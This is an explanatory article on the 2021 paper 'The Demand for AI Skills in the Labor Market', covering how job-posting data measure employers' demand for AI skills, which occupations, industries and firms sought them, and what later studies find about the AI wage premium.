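# "The Demand for AI Skills in the Labor Market" (2021): What Job Postings Show About AI Hiring and Pay

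## The paper and how it counts demand for AI skills

*The Demand for AI Skills in the Labor Market* is a 2021 article in the journal *Labour Economics* by Liudmila Alekseeva, José Azar, Mireia Giné, Sampsa Samila and Bledi Taska. The five economists used the text of online job ads to estimate US employers' demand for artificial intelligence (AI) skills between 2010 and 2019, which employers wanted those skills, and what pay they offered. They found that demand rose steeply in most industries and occupations. Ads that asked for AI skills offered 11% more pay than other ads from the same firm, and 5% more than other ads with the same job title. These results bear on two continuing disputes, over whether the extra pay rewards the skill itself and whether firms that hire for AI end up employing more or fewer people.

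An earlier version came out in January 2020 as a discussion paper of the Centre for Economic Policy Research, a network of economists based in Europe. The abstract of that version, *The Demand for AI Skills in the Labor Market* (Azar, Alekseeva and colleagues, 2020), reported a "large" wage premium without giving a figure. The journal version, which appeared online on 18 May 2021, gives the two percentages. Between the two versions, every author except Azar wrote a companion paper with data from the same source. In *AI Adoption and Firm Performance*, Alekseeva, Giné and colleagues (2020) asked whether firms that hire for AI grow faster. To do so, they had to explain in detail how they turned ads into a measure of AI use.

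### Why job ads

When work on the paper began, nobody could look up which American firms used AI. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2021), in *AI and Jobs*, noted that economists lacked systematic evidence even on whether AI adoption, and not just press coverage of it, had grown much. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, note that the Census Bureau's files linking workers to employers record wages but not occupations, so researchers cannot use them to identify machine-learning engineers.

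Job ads offer a way around this. A firm that wants to apply AI to its own data needs people who can fit the software to its needs, and it usually has to advertise for them. In the companion paper, Alekseeva and colleagues argue that AI depends more heavily on such specialized staff than other information technology does, so they treat hiring as a proxy for AI use. That seems reasonable for the 2010s, when using machine learning often meant building something, but it misses firms that buy a finished AI product from a vendor and hire nobody.

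The ads came from Burning Glass Technologies, a company that collects online job postings and turns their text into data. Taska worked there, and QS, the education company where he is now chief economist, says he held the same post at Burning Glass. Burning Glass merged with Emsi, another labor-data firm, in 2021, and the following summer Taska (2022) announced the merged company's new name, Lightcast, in *Data Is in Our DNA*. Papers written since then use either name for largely the same data.

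Having an insider on the team helped. Taska knew the company's classification of skills from within, and the company provided both the data and a table linking employer names in the ads to Compustat, a database of listed companies' accounts. This table was then extended by hand for the companion paper. Acemoglu and colleagues also thank Taska for access to the same data. Several studies that look independent therefore rely on one company's collection and coding, and an error there would affect all of them.

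O'Kane, writing as Lightcast's research director in *Using Online Labor Market Data to Measure AI Impact*, describes such data as widely available but not public, and expensive to assemble. Outside researchers with a license can rerun the counts, but it is much harder for them to audit the earlier step, in which the company's software assigns a standard skill to a phrase in an ad. Nothing in the published record suggests that Taska's job biased the results. Still, the company had an obvious interest in its data looking good, so outside checks are more valuable than usual.

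### From an ad to an AI share

By 2020 Burning Glass was scanning more than 40,000 job boards and company websites with programs that visit pages and copy the ads. Most sites contribute very few ads. *Understanding Online Job Ads Data*, a Georgetown University technical report (Carnevale, Jayasundera and Repnikov, 2014), found that 501 sources supplied 91% of the ads collected since 2010, when the company was browsing about 15,000 sources. Employers often post the same job in several places, so the software compares fields such as employer, title and location and discards repeats. The company says this removes more than half of the ads collected. The same ad counts as new after 60 days.

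Another program then breaks each ad's text into about 70 fields, including job title, employer, location, education, experience, pay (if stated) and skills. It uses context to distinguish jobs at a university from jobs that call for a university degree. If an ad doesn't name the industry, the program infers it from the text, for example assigning an ad that mentions "patient care" to health care.

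The economists' own work starts here. Alekseeva and colleagues compared the skills in each ad with a fixed list of AI skills and flagged the ad if it named at least one. A single match is enough, and ten matches count no more than one. They then divided:

AI share of firm *i* in year *t* = (firm *i*'s postings in year *t* that name at least one AI skill) ÷ (all of firm *i*'s postings in year *t*)

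The same division works for an occupation, an industry or the whole economy. The companion paper covers about 190.2 million US postings from January 2010 to July 2019, excluding internships.

Suppose an insurer posts 2,000 ads in a year: 200 for IT staff, 100 for managers and 1,700 for everyone else. Twenty of the IT ads name a skill on the list, as do two of the management ads and eight of the rest. The insurer's AI share is 30 out of 2,000, or 1.5%. Within IT it is 10%, and within management 2%. If the insurer cuts its other recruitment the following year and posts only 1,000 ads, 30 of them again for AI, its AI share doubles to 3%, although it is looking for as many AI workers as before. The share can therefore rise either because a firm posts more AI ads or because it posts fewer other ads.

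### Testing the list

The companion paper includes its list, which has 71 rows. The entries include whole fields such as machine learning and computer vision, methods such as random forests and support vector machines, and many named products such as TensorFlow, Keras and IBM Watson. No openly available source confirms that the 2021 article used exactly the same list. A close match is likely because four people worked on both papers at about the same time, using the same company's data, but the details below come from the companion paper.

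"Vowpal" and "Wabbit" appear in the list as two skills, though Vowpal Wabbit is one piece of software. This is harmless because an ad counts once no matter how many skills it matches. The ambiguous terms are more worrying. "Tokenization" can mean cutting text into units for a language program, but in the payments business it means replacing a card number with a substitute code. "Decision Trees" can refer to a machine-learning method or to a diagram that consultants draw to lay out choices. "Image Processing" covers much ordinary photographic and medical work. ANTLR is a tool for writing programming-language parsers, and iThink is business simulation software. Neither has much to do with AI as most people would understand it.

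False matches matter more for AI than for a common skill because AI ads are rare. Among the listed companies in the companion paper's main sample, the average AI share was 0.35%, or 35 ads in 10,000. If seven of those 35 were about card payments or flowcharts, a fifth of the measured demand would be spurious. The broad entries, "Machine Learning" and "Artificial Intelligence", probably account for most of the matches, in which case the odd entries distort national totals only slightly. They could distort the count more in a field like payments, where genuine AI ads may be few.

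Acemoglu and colleagues used the same data to draw up a shorter "narrow" list, which omits "Tokenization", "Decision Trees", ANTLR and iThink. The printed version includes "Predictive Models", a skill many statisticians without any AI training could claim, but leaves out "Artificial Intelligence" and TensorFlow. An ad whose only relevant skill was "Artificial Intelligence" would therefore count under the longer list but not under the narrow one. They also built a broad measure from every skill in the company's clusters for machine learning, artificial intelligence, natural language processing and data science. They kept it for robustness checks because they were concerned that it would include general IT work.

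The measure also misses some AI jobs. An ad for someone to "build models that predict which customers will cancel", listing only Python and statistics, may well describe a machine-learning job, but it isn't counted because it includes no skill on the list. For this reason, Alekseeva and colleagues call their measure relatively conservative and say it may be a lower bound on AI adoption. They support relying on skills named in ads by citing an argument from earlier work that Taska co-wrote, that employers tend to be specific about the skills they need while a technology is still new.

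"Lower bound" is a little too strong, though, because the ambiguous entries and hype can both inflate the count. O'Kane warns that as AI becomes popular, employers may add it to an ad without really needing the skill. Some researchers guard against this by sorting AI skills into generic and specific ones and counting an ad only if it asks for at least one specific skill. The 71-row list has no such safeguard, so an ad that mentions only "artificial intelligence" still counts. The measure probably does understate how many firms *used* AI, because many bought it ready-made. It is less clear whether the measure understates how many ads sought AI skills.

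Babina and colleagues object to fixed lists altogether. They argue that any list drawn up in advance will be arbitrary, labeling some loosely related jobs as AI and missing skills that nobody thought to include, and that this gets worse in a field where new tools keep appearing. Their alternative lets the ads themselves determine which skills belong. For each of about 15,000 skills they compute a score:

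score of skill *s* = (ads that require *s* and also mention a core AI skill) ÷ (all ads that require *s*)

Each skill's score is the share of ads asking for it that also mention a core skill: artificial intelligence, machine learning, natural language processing or computer vision. A mention in the job title counts too. TensorFlow scores 0.9, and Microsoft Office scores 0.003. An ad counts as an AI ad if the average score of all the skills it requires is above 0.1. The team chose that cutoff after inspecting ads by hand.

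This measure is broader because skills that merely accompany AI can cause an ad to be counted as an AI job. The companion paper calls its own method more conservative because it leaves out skills that often accompany AI but mainly serve other purposes. It also acknowledges that a fixed list adapts poorly when an older skill finds a new use in AI.

But the averaging can also make the broader measure stricter. If an ad asks for TensorFlow and nine office skills, each scoring as low as Microsoft Office, its average is 0.093, just under the cutoff, so it does not count. It does count under the 71-row list, which includes any ad where an AI skill appears, while the averaging includes only ads where AI makes up a fair part of the work. The list is arguably better for studying how AI skills spread into management or sales, since a manager's ad may name AI once among a dozen other things.

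A list compiled at the end of the period it covers can miss earlier terms for the same work. Several of the products on this list did not exist in 2010. An employer who wanted similar work done that year would have had to describe it in other terms, perhaps "data mining" or "statistical modeling", neither of which is on the list. Some of the measured growth may therefore be a change of vocabulary, though it is hard to say how much.

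### What a posting represents

Even a perfect list would only describe jobs that employers advertise online. Carnevale and colleagues estimated that 60 to 70% of US openings were online by 2013. They estimated coverage at 80 to 90% for jobs requiring at least a bachelor's degree, 30 to 40% for jobs requiring some college or an associate's degree, and 40 to 60% for jobs requiring a high school diploma. They call these back-of-the-envelope figures, and about half of the ads did not state an education requirement. Construction and government were among the most underrepresented sectors.

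This tilt inflates the measured share of openings that require AI skills across the whole economy, because the openings missing from online ads are mostly for jobs that seldom require them. If online ads covered 65% of openings and none of the others involved AI, a measured share of 0.6% would correspond to a true share of about 0.4%. The distortion should be much smaller in comparisons between ads from the same firm or with the same job title.

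The job-ad data match official figures fairly well. Carnevale and colleagues found a correlation of nearly 0.75 with the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey, a government survey of about 16,400 workplaces. *New Skills, Higher Pay* (Koll, Li and Tavares, 2026) reports higher figures from Lightcast, the company that collects the ads. Lightcast estimates that it has captured 92.6% of surveyed openings on average since 2013, with a correlation of 0.87. Part of the difference may be real improvement, since the company now collects from more than 220,000 sources. But adding sources and improving the crawlers can also raise the count of ads when the labor market hasn't changed.

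Acemoglu and colleagues also found that the ads track the official series closely, except for a dip in postings between 2015 and 2017, which they attribute to differences in how the two sources define a vacancy. AI hiring took off in those same years, and fewer total postings push the AI share up. But the dip cannot be the main reason the share rose, because the companion paper shows that the raw number of AI postings also rose several times over.

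Finally, the number of ads can differ from the number of hires. An employer may use one ad to recruit five salespeople, or post an ad without having a vacancy. Carnevale and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that some employers, especially in information technology, advertise just to see who is available. Under the 60-day rule, a post that stays open for months can enter the data more than once, so jobs that are hard to fill may be overcounted, and in the 2010s these plausibly included AI jobs. Ads also record only recruitment, so the data show no change when a firm retrains its existing analysts in machine learning.

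Résumés provide the best check on whether job ads reflect real hiring. Babina and colleagues obtained about 535 million career profiles from another company, Cognism, and measured the share of each listed US firm's employees who worked in AI. This share was highly correlated with the firm's advertised demand for AI workers. The match is good evidence that ads follow hiring, at least among listed companies and the roughly 65% of ads that name the employer. However, the team used its own scoring method, so the result supports using job ads as a source but is weaker evidence for the 71-row list.

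## Which occupations, industries and firms asked for AI skills

Demand for AI skills rose steeply in the 2010s from a very low level. In their abstract, Azar and colleagues called the increase between 2010 and 2019 "dramatic" but gave no figure. Mohnen and Lee, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, later used job ads supplied by the same company and a list of 173 AI skills in *Recent Trends in the Demand for AI Skills*. They found that AI postings rose from 0.16% of all US postings in 2010 to 0.84% in 2019, which they describe as in line with the 2021 article.

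The share of job ads that named an AI skill rose fivefold in the nine years to 2019, or about 20% a year, from 16 in 10,000 to 84. More than 99% of ads in 2019 still named no AI skill.

The growth in demand for AI skills was particular to AI, not part of a broader rise in mentions of technology. Between 2010 and 2019, the share of ads asking for general computer skills stayed nearly flat, and the share asking for specialized software fell slightly. These figures come from the 2021 article, as reported in a note in *By Degree(s)* (Galeano, Hodge and Ruder, 2025). Some of the growth may still reflect new names for older work.

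### Many firms, few ads

The companion paper shows the same contrast inside firms. Alekseeva and colleagues followed about 1,300 listed companies, leaving out the information and professional services sectors because firms there often build AI for others. The proportion of these companies that posted at least one AI ad rose from 17% in 2010 to 45% in 2018. The proportion looking for a manager with AI skills rose from 4% to 22%, and more than half of that increase came after 2016. Yet the AI share averaged only 0.35% over all firms and years from 2010 to 2018, including 1.24% for IT jobs and 0.15% for management jobs.

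These figures are consistent because a company counts toward the 45% if it posts even one AI ad in a year. The typical company in the sample posted roughly 200 ads a year (averaged on a logarithmic scale, so that a few very large companies don't dominate). If each of those ads has a 0.1% chance of naming an AI skill, the company has an 18% chance of posting at least one AI ad in a year. If the chance per ad rises to 0.4%, the company's chance becomes 55%, even though it would average less than one AI ad a year. Real companies vary far more than this example assumes, but the average AI share in the sample did roughly quadruple over the period.

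So the 45% does not measure what proportion of companies have a serious AI operation. It also favors big recruiters, because a company with 5,000 ads a year would almost certainly post an AI ad even at the 0.1% rate. The AI share of a firm's ads is a fairer way to compare large firms with small ones.

### Occupations and sectors

In the ranking by Azar and colleagues, IT occupations had the highest demand for AI skills, followed by architecture and engineering, the life, physical and social sciences, and then management. Galeano and colleagues found that IT still had a large lead in 2024. That year, 12.3% of ads for computer and mathematical jobs asked for an AI skill, up from 1.6% in 2010, while no other occupation group exceeded 3.2%. The four other groups above 2% were the three that followed IT in the earlier ranking, plus business and financial operations.

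Management is the least obvious entry on that list. Alekseeva and colleagues argue that someone with authority has to decide which problem AI should solve, what data it needs, and how the firm will act on its output. That would explain why firms wanted some managers who understood the technology. The average share of management ads asking for AI skills grew about twentyfold in their sample, but it started so low that the multiple is not very informative.

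*Occupational Convergence or Divergence?* (2026) covers ten countries and reports that technical jobs make up most AI postings, with management and business jobs second at roughly 10 to 20%. Employers advertise so many management jobs that these can make up a sizeable part of AI recruitment even when few ads for managers ask for AI skills.

The share of ads asking for AI skills also varied widely with the education required. In 2024, according to Galeano and colleagues, 4.7% of ads requiring a bachelor's degree asked for an AI skill, compared with 1.4% of those requiring an associate degree and 0.5% of those requiring a high school diploma. Below the bachelor's level, demand for AI skills grew mostly in computer jobs.

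The 2020 abstract ranked information first among sectors, followed by professional services and finance. The order was the same in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of AI statistics, gives AI shares of 13.2% for information, 6.5% for professional, scientific and technical services, and 5.3% for finance and insurance. Manufacturing followed at 4.7%.

Job ads miss AI that firms buy from other companies, so this ranking probably reflects where people build AI more than where they use it. When an insurer pays a consultancy to develop a model, the consultancy's ads for AI skills count toward professional services. Finance is the most interesting of the three industries because banks and insurers mostly want AI for their own business.

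Demand has also spread. Mohnen and Lee found that few occupations had AI skills in at least 1% of their ads until 2015, but by 2024 nearly a quarter did, including technical writers and proofreaders. So did 29% of industries, but only 13% of local labor markets. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of ads asking for AI skills rose in all 15 sectors that Stanford HAI lists, and it nearly doubled in real estate, from 1.1% to 2.1%. Administrative support and waste management had the lowest share, at under 0.5%.

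### Large, well-funded firms

Azar and colleagues found higher demand for AI skills at firms with a larger market value, more cash, and more spending on research and development (R&D). The companion paper has a similar analysis, with the details laid out. It relates a firm's AI share to its traits one year earlier:

AI share of firm *i* in year *t* + 1 = β × (trait of firm *i* in year *t*) + industry effect + year effect + error

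The industry effect accounts for differences between industries, such as banks asking for more AI skills than restaurants, and the year effect removes the general upward trend. β measures the remaining difference between firms with more and less of the trait. Alekseeva and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of market value was associated with an AI share 0.33 percentage points higher, a difference nearly as large as the average share. They weighted firms by employment, so the estimate mostly describes big employers.

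Cash and R&D were less robust predictors. Each predicted a higher AI share when tested alone, but when the regression included all the traits, the link with cash weakened and the link with R&D was no longer statistically significant. Firms that spend heavily on R&D may ask for AI skills largely because they are also valuable and rich in cash. AI shares were also higher at firms recruiting in areas with higher wages and more college graduates.

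This is decent evidence that AI hiring in the 2010s was concentrated in large, well-funded firms. Size could plausibly lead to AI hiring, because a large firm has more data and can spread the cost of a specialist team over more sales. But the same pattern would appear if AI helped firms grow, if investors bid up the shares of companies they saw hiring AI specialists, or if well-run firms tended both to grow and to adopt new technology early.

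Measuring the traits a year earlier does little to separate these explanations. A retailer might start hiring AI staff in 2013, grow because of it, and still be hiring them in 2017. The regression would pair its 2016 size with its 2017 AI share, so size would appear to come first even though AI hiring caused the growth.

Firms' traits at the start of the period are more informative, because so few firms were hiring for AI then. Alekseeva and colleagues cite a finding by Babina and colleagues that firms' initial sales, cash and R&D intensity predicted their later AI adoption. AI is therefore unlikely to have caused the whole size gap, though a common cause such as good management remains possible.

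Smaller firms have since joined the rise. Castaneda, Bone and Stephany (2025), in *Pay and Beyond*, revised in October 2026, studied a random sample of ten million US ads from 2018 to 2025. They sorted firms by how many ads each had in 2018, so that firms that grew after adopting AI would not move into the "large" group. Demand for AI skills increased sharply after late 2022 among small and medium-sized firms, large firms, and S&P 500 members. The sorting is crude, since the cutoff is six ads in the sample, and a rise in every group does not necessarily mean that small firms have caught up. The paper also cites OECD figures showing that firms with 10 to 49 employees use AI at less than a third of the rate of large firms.

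### Current shares, and why they don't extend the old line

Every count has the US AI share well above its 2019 level, but the counts use different lists of skills.

| Source | AI skills on the list | Earlier US AI share | Latest US AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohnen and Lee | 173 | 0.16% (2010), 0.84% (2019) | 1.62% (January to August 2024) |
| Galeano and colleagues | 349 | 0.5% (2010) | 1.7% (2024) |
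| Stanford HAI | more than 300 | not comparable across editions | 2.56% (2025) |
| Castaneda and colleagues | 279 | 1 to 1.5% (2018 to late 2022) | nearly 3.5% (end of 2025) |

The first two rows come from the same regional Federal Reserve bank, and both use Lightcast's ads. Their shares for 2024 are nearly the same, but for 2010 the longer skill list gives about three times the share of the shorter one. AI demand therefore grew a little over threefold by the longer list and tenfold by the shorter. The longer list, from Galeano and colleagues, adds Lightcast's category for natural language processing and 55 hand-picked skills, including pattern recognition. The gap probably narrowed because many ads in 2010 mentioned older terms like pattern recognition and nothing else on the list, while by 2024 ads with those terms usually named AI or machine learning too.

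The AI share dipped in 2023 before rebounding. Galeano and colleagues cite Lightcast's explanation that big technology employers cut their recruitment that year and shifted it toward service and operations jobs. The two figures for 2025, 2.56% and nearly 3.5%, differ partly because the first averages the whole year and the second describes the end of it, when demand was still climbing.

Lightcast also updates its list of AI skills every year, according to Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026). Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2025* (2025) put the US share for 2024 at about 1.8%. For the next edition, the company added 24 skills and a new group for "agentic" AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, according to Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The difference between 1.8%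 and 2.56% therefore reflects both growth and a change of definition.

However, the new terms can explain only part of the AI share. Stanford HAI found that 0.41% of all US ads in 2025 named a generative AI skill and 0.23% named a skill related to AI agents. Even if none of those ads had named any other AI skill, the AI share without them would be about 1.9%.

What the ads mean has also changed, and that is harder to correct for. In the 2010s, employers posting AI jobs usually wanted someone to build or adapt a model. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) points out that Lightcast's generative AI label also covers jobs that involve using the tools. An ad for a marketer who will draft copy with a chatbot can therefore count as much as an ad for a machine-learning engineer. The wording has shifted in the same direction. Mohnen and Lee found that machine-learning terms fell from 40–50%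 of all AI skills mentioned in 2010–2016 to 30% in 2024, while terms containing "AI" rose from 10–20% to 45%. Ads naming a machine-learning skill made up 0.99% of US postings in 2025, and this measure is probably closer to the one in the 2021 article.

European figures show how much the method alone can matter. In *How AI reshapes skill demand in European firms*, Feimi, Gathmann and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract skills from Lightcast ads in Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg, and weighted the ads to match actual hiring. They found AI skills in 2% of ads on average between 2018 and 2023. Using Lightcast's own skill list, Stanford HAI reports only 1.1% for Germany and 1.0% for France in 2025, even after several more years of growth. Lightcast also changed the underlying data. In November 2025 it revised how it tags skills in French and German, and two months later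 it added sources that raised its count of German ads for 2025 by about 20%.

The latest change to Lightcast's skill classification came on October 23, 2026. According to the *Analyst Platform Changelog*, Lightcast added a top-level category for AI skills, with subcategories for copilots and chatbots and for applied generative AI, and merged more than 1,000 overlapping skills across the whole classification. Anyone who uses the new category to calculate an AI share for 2026 will have to recalculate earlier years the same way before comparing them.

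## What the AI wage premium measures

In "The Demand for AI Skills in the Labor Market" (2021), the AI wage premium is the extra pay offered in job ads that ask for AI skills. It is 11% among ads from the same firm and 5% among ads with the same job title. The premium is highest for managers, and firms with a high share of AI ads also offer more pay in their non-AI ads. Ads that ask for AI skills usually differ from other ads in other ways too, so the premium does not isolate the market price of knowing machine learning.

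### Same firm, same title

Economists estimate premiums like these with a wage regression that includes fixed effects. Here is a generic version, which may be simpler than the article's own:

log(posted wage in ad *i*) = β × (AI skill in ad *i*) + firm effect + year effect + other controls + error

"AI skill" equals 1 if the ad names an AI skill and 0 if it doesn't. The firm effect is a separate number for each firm that accounts for how high or low its pay is overall, so β measures only the pay difference between a firm's AI ads and its other ads. To compare ads with the same job title, a researcher adds a title effect or uses it instead of the firm effect. β is in log points, which are close to percentages when small (0.05 is 5.1%) but not when large (0.43 is 54%).

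Suppose a bank offers $120,000 in non-AI ads and a retailer offers $60,000, and both add 11% for AI skills. The bank posts 90 AI ads and 100 non-AI ads, while the retailer posts 10 AI ads and 900 non-AI ads. The average AI ad offers about $126,500 and the average non-AI ad $66,000, a gap of 92%. Most of that gap arises because the high-paying bank posts most of the AI ads. Including a firm effect removes this part and leaves the 11%.

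For a job that pays $100,000 without AI skills, the article's two estimates imply pay of $111,000 and $105,000 with them. In the first estimate, the $100,000 baseline is the pay in the same firm's other ads, which may be for quite different work. In the second, it is the pay in other ads with the same job title, which may come from other firms.

The premium is smaller among ads with the same job title because firms seldom ask for AI skills in their lower-paid jobs. A firm's AI ads are mostly for engineers and scientists, while its other ads may be for receptionists and drivers. Unless the regression also controls for occupation, the premium includes the pay gap between these jobs.

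The 11% premium can be split into 5 points for the skill and 6 for the type of job only if both regressions use the same ads and the same-title regression keeps the firm effect and every other control. If the same-title regression drops the firm effect, the 5% still includes some of the gap between high-paying and low-paying employers. The published abstract gives both figures but doesn't list the other controls. The 11% looks small for a comparison between AI engineers and everyone else at a firm, so the same-firm regression probably also held some traits of the job or the candidate constant.

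Comparing ads with the same job title can also leave out part of the pay gain from AI skills. When an analyst's job comes to require machine learning, the employer may rename it "machine learning engineer" and raise the pay. Comparing it only with other machine learning engineers then misses the raise. Koll and colleagues analyzed 53 million US ads with stated pay from 2020 to 2024. They found that a new job title alone brought no extra pay, but ads that combined a new title with a new skill offered about 1.7% on top of the usual premium for the skill. The 5% could therefore understate the value of an AI skill as easily as overstate it.

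### Scarcity or sorting

One explanation of the premium is scarcity. Learning to build machine-learning systems takes years, and demand for people who could do it grew several times over in the 2010s, so employers had to bid against each other. If this is right, the premium should remain when researchers compare similar candidates in similar jobs at the same firm. It should also be larger for skills that are harder to learn, grow when demand rises faster than supply, and shrink as more graduates enter the field.

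The premium could instead reflect sorting. An employer who asks for TensorFlow probably also wants a strong mathematician, plans to give that person difficult work, and can afford to pay well. Such a hire would earn more than average even if AI skills had no value of their own. If sorting explains the premium, it should fall each time a researcher controls for the candidate, the job or the firm, and firms with many AI ads should also pay more for other work.

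Azar and colleagues found that firms seeking AI skills also offer higher pay in their non-AI ads. This can't explain the 11% premium, which comes from comparing ads within the same firm, but it is a good reason to distrust any estimate that doesn't control for the firm. The finding is also ambiguous, since AI might raise the pay of a firm's other staff by making them more productive. In India, however, Copestake, Marczinek and colleagues (2023) found in *AI and Services-Led Growth* that where a firm's AI hiring grew faster, its pay offers in non-AI ads grew more slowly, mainly because it advertised fewer skilled managerial jobs.

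The high premium for managers fits both explanations. People who understand both AI and running a business may be especially rare. But "manager" covers both the head of a shop and the head of a research division, so AI ads may be concentrated in the bigger jobs. The pattern doesn't seem to be specific to AI, since Koll and colleagues found that managers also had the largest premium for new skills in general, at about 6%, compared with 2 to 3% for clerical and elementary jobs.

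### What later estimates hold constant

The later estimates in the table below range from 1.4% to 28%, and much of the spread comes from differences in what each comparison holds constant. Besides the American and Indian studies, the table includes a British study, *Skills or Degree?* (Bone, Ehlinger and Stephany, 2024), and a widely quoted Lightcast press release, *AI Skills Command 28% Salary Premium as Demand Shifts Beyond Tech Industry* (2025). *Are Artificial Intelligence (AI) Skills a Reward or a Gamble?* (Pouliakas, Santangelo and Dupire, 2025) uses a survey of workers in 29 European countries instead of job ads.

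| Source | Data | Held constant | AI premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcast | Job ads | Nothing stated | 28% |
| Bone and colleagues | UK ads, 2018–2024 | Education, experience, year, region, 16 industries, 9 occupation groups | 23% |
| Copestake and colleagues | Indian service-sector ads, 2010–2019 | Education, experience, firm | 19% |
| Copestake and colleagues | Same | The above, plus occupation or role | 13–17% |
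| Koll and colleagues | US ads, 2020–2024 | Firm, occupation and county, each by year; number of skills listed | 9% for developing AI, 4% for using it |
| Koll and colleagues | Same | Firm and year; same occupation, industry and county in the same year; number of skills listed | 6% for developing AI, 1.4% for using it |
| Pouliakas and colleagues | European programmers, 2021 | Age, gender, education, country | 7–8% |
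| Pouliakas and colleagues | Same | The above, plus tenure, industry, occupation and job demands; in one version, performance pay | 4–6% |

Lightcast's 28% is most likely a raw pay gap. The release compares ads that include AI skills with ads that don't and mentions no adjustment. It puts the difference at nearly $18,000 a year, which implies that the other ads offered about $64,000. That looks like average pay across all kinds of work, so the comparison probably includes jobs as different as machine learning engineer and cashier. Fortune (2025) reported that adding AI skills to a job description could cost employers 28% more, but a pay gap between different jobs doesn't show that.

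Raw gaps can be much larger than 28%. In the British data, AI ads offered around 75% more than average before any controls. In India, median pay in AI ads was double that in other ads, but the AI ads were also almost twice as likely to require a master's degree and more than seven times as likely to require a doctorate. Once Copestake and colleagues controlled for education, experience and firm, a 19% premium remained, so sorting accounts for most of the raw gap. Adding occupation or role lowered the premium by only another 2 to 6 points, which leaves part of the gap that sorting on these characteristics doesn't explain.

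The British estimate of a 23% premium comes from Bone and colleagues, who sorted jobs into only nine occupation groups and did not control for the employer. In the British classification, a single group includes nurses, teachers and software developers. The comparison is therefore looser than the World Economic Forum's *These 3 charts show how AI is affecting wages, job quality* (February 2026) suggests when it presents the 23% as the advantage over "otherwise comparable candidates". Castaneda and colleagues cite another UK estimate of around 9% for AI and cybersecurity skills.

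Ads that required skills for developing AI offered about 6% higher pay in the strictest US comparison, which controls for each firm in each year and for each combination of occupation, industry and county. Differences between firms or types of work can't explain much of that premium. It could still reflect more able candidates, because the regression controls for the number of skills in an ad but not for the education or experience required. The study also counts only AI skills that were rare in ads in 2010 and 2011, so the premium may partly reflect how new those skills were.

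In the same tight comparison, skills in using AI tools brought a wage premium of 1.4%, while new skills unrelated to AI brought 1.6%. Employers apparently paid about as much for familiarity with AI applications as for other skills newly added to a job's requirements.

Pouliakas and colleagues used European survey data to compare the pay of programmers who wrote code using AI methods with that of programmers who didn't. The AI group earned roughly 9% more after controlling for industry and occupation. The gap fell to about 6% after also controlling for how complex and skill-intensive each person's work was, and to about 4% after adding performance-related pay. So part of the premium is associated with harder jobs, even among programmers.

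That survey may overcount AI developers. About half of all programmers surveyed said they had used AI methods in the previous month, which seems high for spring 2021, and online respondents said so far more often than phone respondents. If many ordinary programmers were counted as AI developers, the true premium for AI developers is probably higher than the survey's estimate.

### Signs of scarcity

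Controls can show how much of the premium is due to sorting. The rest could reflect unmeasured ability just as well as a scarcity of AI skills, so attributing it to scarcity requires separate evidence.

The pay gap between developing and using AI is one piece of evidence for scarcity, since far fewer people can train a model than can use a chatbot. But sorting could produce the same gap if developer jobs are more demanding in ways that occupation codes miss. Bone and colleagues tested scarcity more directly and found that the AI premium was higher in occupations where more ads asked for AI skills. However, growth in demand over the previous two years didn't predict the premium. Scarcity should be clearest where demand has just jumped, so these results are weak evidence for it at best.

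Xiang (2026), in *Digital Skill Premia, Wage Dispersion, and Skill Complementarity*, provides a longer series from China, estimating the premium year by year in ads from listed firms and their affiliates. It rose from about 35% in 2016 to around 55% in 2018 and 2019, then fell to roughly 25% by 2022 and 2023 before recovering a little. Xiang attributes the rise to a rush for talent created by deep learning, and the fall to the supply of graduates catching up with demand. The pattern fits a premium for scarce skills well, but the share of ads asking for AI skills also doubled between 2016 and 2025. If the newer ads were for more ordinary jobs, the average premium would have fallen even if pay for specialists had held steady.

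In the United States, Castaneda and colleagues found that the premium rose most among small and medium-sized firms as demand surged after late 2022. Ads for AI jobs were also more likely than comparable ads to mention remote work, parental leave and an inclusive culture. Judging by the ads, then, the extra pay doesn't seem to compensate for worse conditions. Either competition for scarce workers or AI workers sorting into better employers would produce this pattern.

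A hiring experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of AI skills. For *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026), researchers showed pairs of generated CVs to about 1,700 hiring professionals in the US and UK. The CVs varied in whether they listed AI skills and whether a company, professional body or university had certified those skills. According to the World Economic Forum article, candidates with AI skills were 8 to 15% more likely to get an interview.

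Because the CVs were otherwise identical, real differences in ability can't have caused the preference. Recruiters may still have taken the AI skills as a sign of general ability or initiative. Certificates rarely made a statistically detectable difference compared with a candidate's own claim to have the skills, which is a little surprising if recruiters mainly cared about proven expertise. The experiment measured interviews, so it doesn't show how much more an employer would pay for them.

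### What posted pay leaves out

All the ad-based estimates measure advertised pay, but many ads don't state a salary. Bone and colleagues found one in 39% of UK ads overall but only 31% of AI ads. Xiang could use about 821,000 of 6.9 million Chinese ads, or 12%. The ads understate the premium if employers omit pay when they expect to negotiate with an exceptional candidate, but they could overstate it if employers state pay mainly when the offer is attractive. The Indian job site, however, requires every employer to enter a salary range, and the premium of 13 to 17% there suggests that missing salaries alone don't explain the premium.

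Posted pay is a reasonable guide to actual pay on average. Koll and colleagues cite work that found that advertised wages closely track the wages of new hires across states, industries and occupations. Taska, the Burning Glass economist on the 2021 article, co-wrote that work. This supports using ads to compare average pay across broad groups, but a 5% gap between two ads with the same title is a much finer difference to measure. Ads may also leave out bonuses and stock. In the European survey, 72% of AI programmers received some performance-related pay, compared with fewer than half of other programmers, so advertised salaries may understate the difference in total pay.

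Many ads that state pay give a range, and researchers usually take the midpoint. When Koll and colleagues kept only ads with a single figure, the premium for any new skill, AI or otherwise, fell from 2.4% to 1.4% in their strictest comparison. They suggest that employers who post exact wages may have more rigid pay scales.

Adjusting for salary ranges makes a far larger difference in Xiang's study of Chinese job ads. Before the adjustment, the AI premium was between 26 and 44%, depending on how Xiang treated extreme salaries. AI ads had ranges averaging 11,676 yuan a month from bottom to top, about twice as wide as in other ads. When Xiang sorted ads into ten groups by the width of their range and compared only ads within the same group, the premium fell to 1.1%. Xiang concludes that salary-range midpoints substantially overstate what AI skills earn.

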